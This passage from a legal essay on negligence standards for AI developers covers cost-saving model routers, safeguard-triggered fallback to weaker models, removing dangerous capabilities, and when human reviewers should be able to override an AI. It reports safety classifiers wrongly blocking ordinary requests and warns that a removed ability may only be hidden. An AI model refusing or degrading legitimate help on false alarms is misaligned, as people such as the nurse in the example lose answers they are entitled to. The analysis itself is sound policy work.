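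Now suppose the router mistakes a quarter of the hard tasks for easy ones. The cheaper model gets 500 tasks that it does badly, and total failures rise from 100 to 150. The company saves another $490 on computing, while other people suffer $50,000 more harm. Under the own-capability standard, the company would profit from the router's mistakes, because the court would excuse the cheaper model's failures on hard tasks and the company would pay for 85 failures instead of 100.

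A peer benchmark applied to the company's overall failure rate would detect the problem only if the limit were below 1.5%. Even then, it would not show that nearly all the extra risk fell on people with hard cases. A court could find that out by treating each use of the cheaper model as a selection and asking how well the router recognises hard tasks, but it would need records of which model answered each request.

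Developers also send requests to weaker models for safety. CyberScoop reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5's safeguards interrupted a conversation, Anthropic let users continue it with the older Sonnet 4, which it considered less risky. The safeguards were meant to block help with subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, but they sometimes flagged normal content. Anthropic said it had reduced these false alarms to a tenth of the original level.

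Switching to the weaker model may make the public safer but give the person asking a worse answer. A nurse who asks about a poison because a child has swallowed it needs the best answer available, and she could get a poorer one if a false alarm triggers the switch. The own-capability standard would excuse the weaker model's mistake. A standard based on the task would also cover the decision to switch, including whether the company told the nurse and whether it offered hospitals a way to verify their identity.

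### Removing dangerous abilities

Lowering a model's ability makes people safer when somebody could use that ability to hurt others. Ramakrishnan points out that biologists lose something when developers train a freely downloadable model not to help cause a pandemic, and the Hand formula can include that loss as part of the burden. Suppose the model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an outbreak that would cost $10 billion, or $10 million a year in expected harm. If removing the ability prevents all of that harm but costs researchers $4 million a year in lost work, the net benefit is $6 million a year.

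A developer that runs the model on its own servers might do better by letting only verified researchers use the ability. This might prevent 90% of the expected harm and cost $2 million in checks and lost work, for a net benefit of $7 million. The developer couldn't do this with a downloadable model, because users could run their own copies without the checks.

Removing knowledge from a model can also be a way to evade a duty of care. Suppose the developer of the garden shop's chatbot removes its knowledge of medicines. This would barely hinder criminals, who could find the information in any pharmacology textbook, but customers would no longer get a warning about herbal tea. Under an own-capability standard, the main gain would be a lighter duty for the developer. A court could tell the two cases apart by comparing the harm each removal prevents with the harm it causes, without working out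 the developer's motive.

Peer benchmarks can lead to the opposite mistake if a court counts every refusal as a failure, because a model that refuses to design viruses would then look worse than one that helps. The comparison should cover only the tasks a firm offers, as long as the firm makes the limits clear. Under an asymmetric standard, the firm would still have to meet the minimum at those tasks but would not have to offer every task its model could learn.

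When Anthropic agreed to make its restriction on Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier models visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system, according to Fortune. Removing an ability from a model may only hide it, so a developer that relies on removal should test whether a determined user can bring the ability back.

### Keeping a human where the AI is safer

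Whether adding a person reduces harm depends on what that person may do, even though it sounds like a precaution under any standard. Suppose a pharmacist reviews Strong's work and catches half of the dangerous prescriptions it misses. Suppose also that, if she can overrule Strong, she wrongly cancels 5% of its correct alarms, perhaps because she has seen many false ones.

| Who decides | Dangerous prescriptions missed per 100 |
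|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 10 |
| Strong alone | 2 |
| Strong, with a pharmacist who can only add alarms | 1 |
| Strong, with a pharmacist who can also cancel alarms | 5.9 |

The pharmacist halves the number of misses when she can only add alarms, but nearly triples it when she can also cancel them. She does more good than harm only if she wrongly cancels at most about 1% of the correct alarms. Somebody must be able to cancel false alarms, or patients will go without medicines they need. The pharmacy could require a second pharmacist to agree before anyone cancels an alarm.

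The evidence that human review can fail is better than the evidence on how to do it well. Yao discusses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and continued to defend it after others questioned whether the cases existed. The lawyers were supposed to catch such errors, but they didn't look the cases up. Review will become harder as AI agents take more actions and act faster, which is one reason Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will be enough.

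A professional standard favours keeping the human while that remains accepted practice, even after the AI has become safer. Judging people by their own capability would also favour keeping the human, because the pharmacist's mistakes would be excusable if she had done her best. Abbott's proposal to judge people by what a computer would have done strongly favours using the AI instead. A rule about careless selection falls between these, because a firm can also choose well or badly when it gives a person the final decision.

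Good evidence comparing an AI with people, such as Waymo's on injury crashes, could make it careless to keep a person in charge of a particular task, if the evidence covers the rare cases in which the person does better. The law may require a person to be involved, as the EU's AI Act will for some high-risk uses, but the firm will often still decide whether that person can cancel an alarm on their own.
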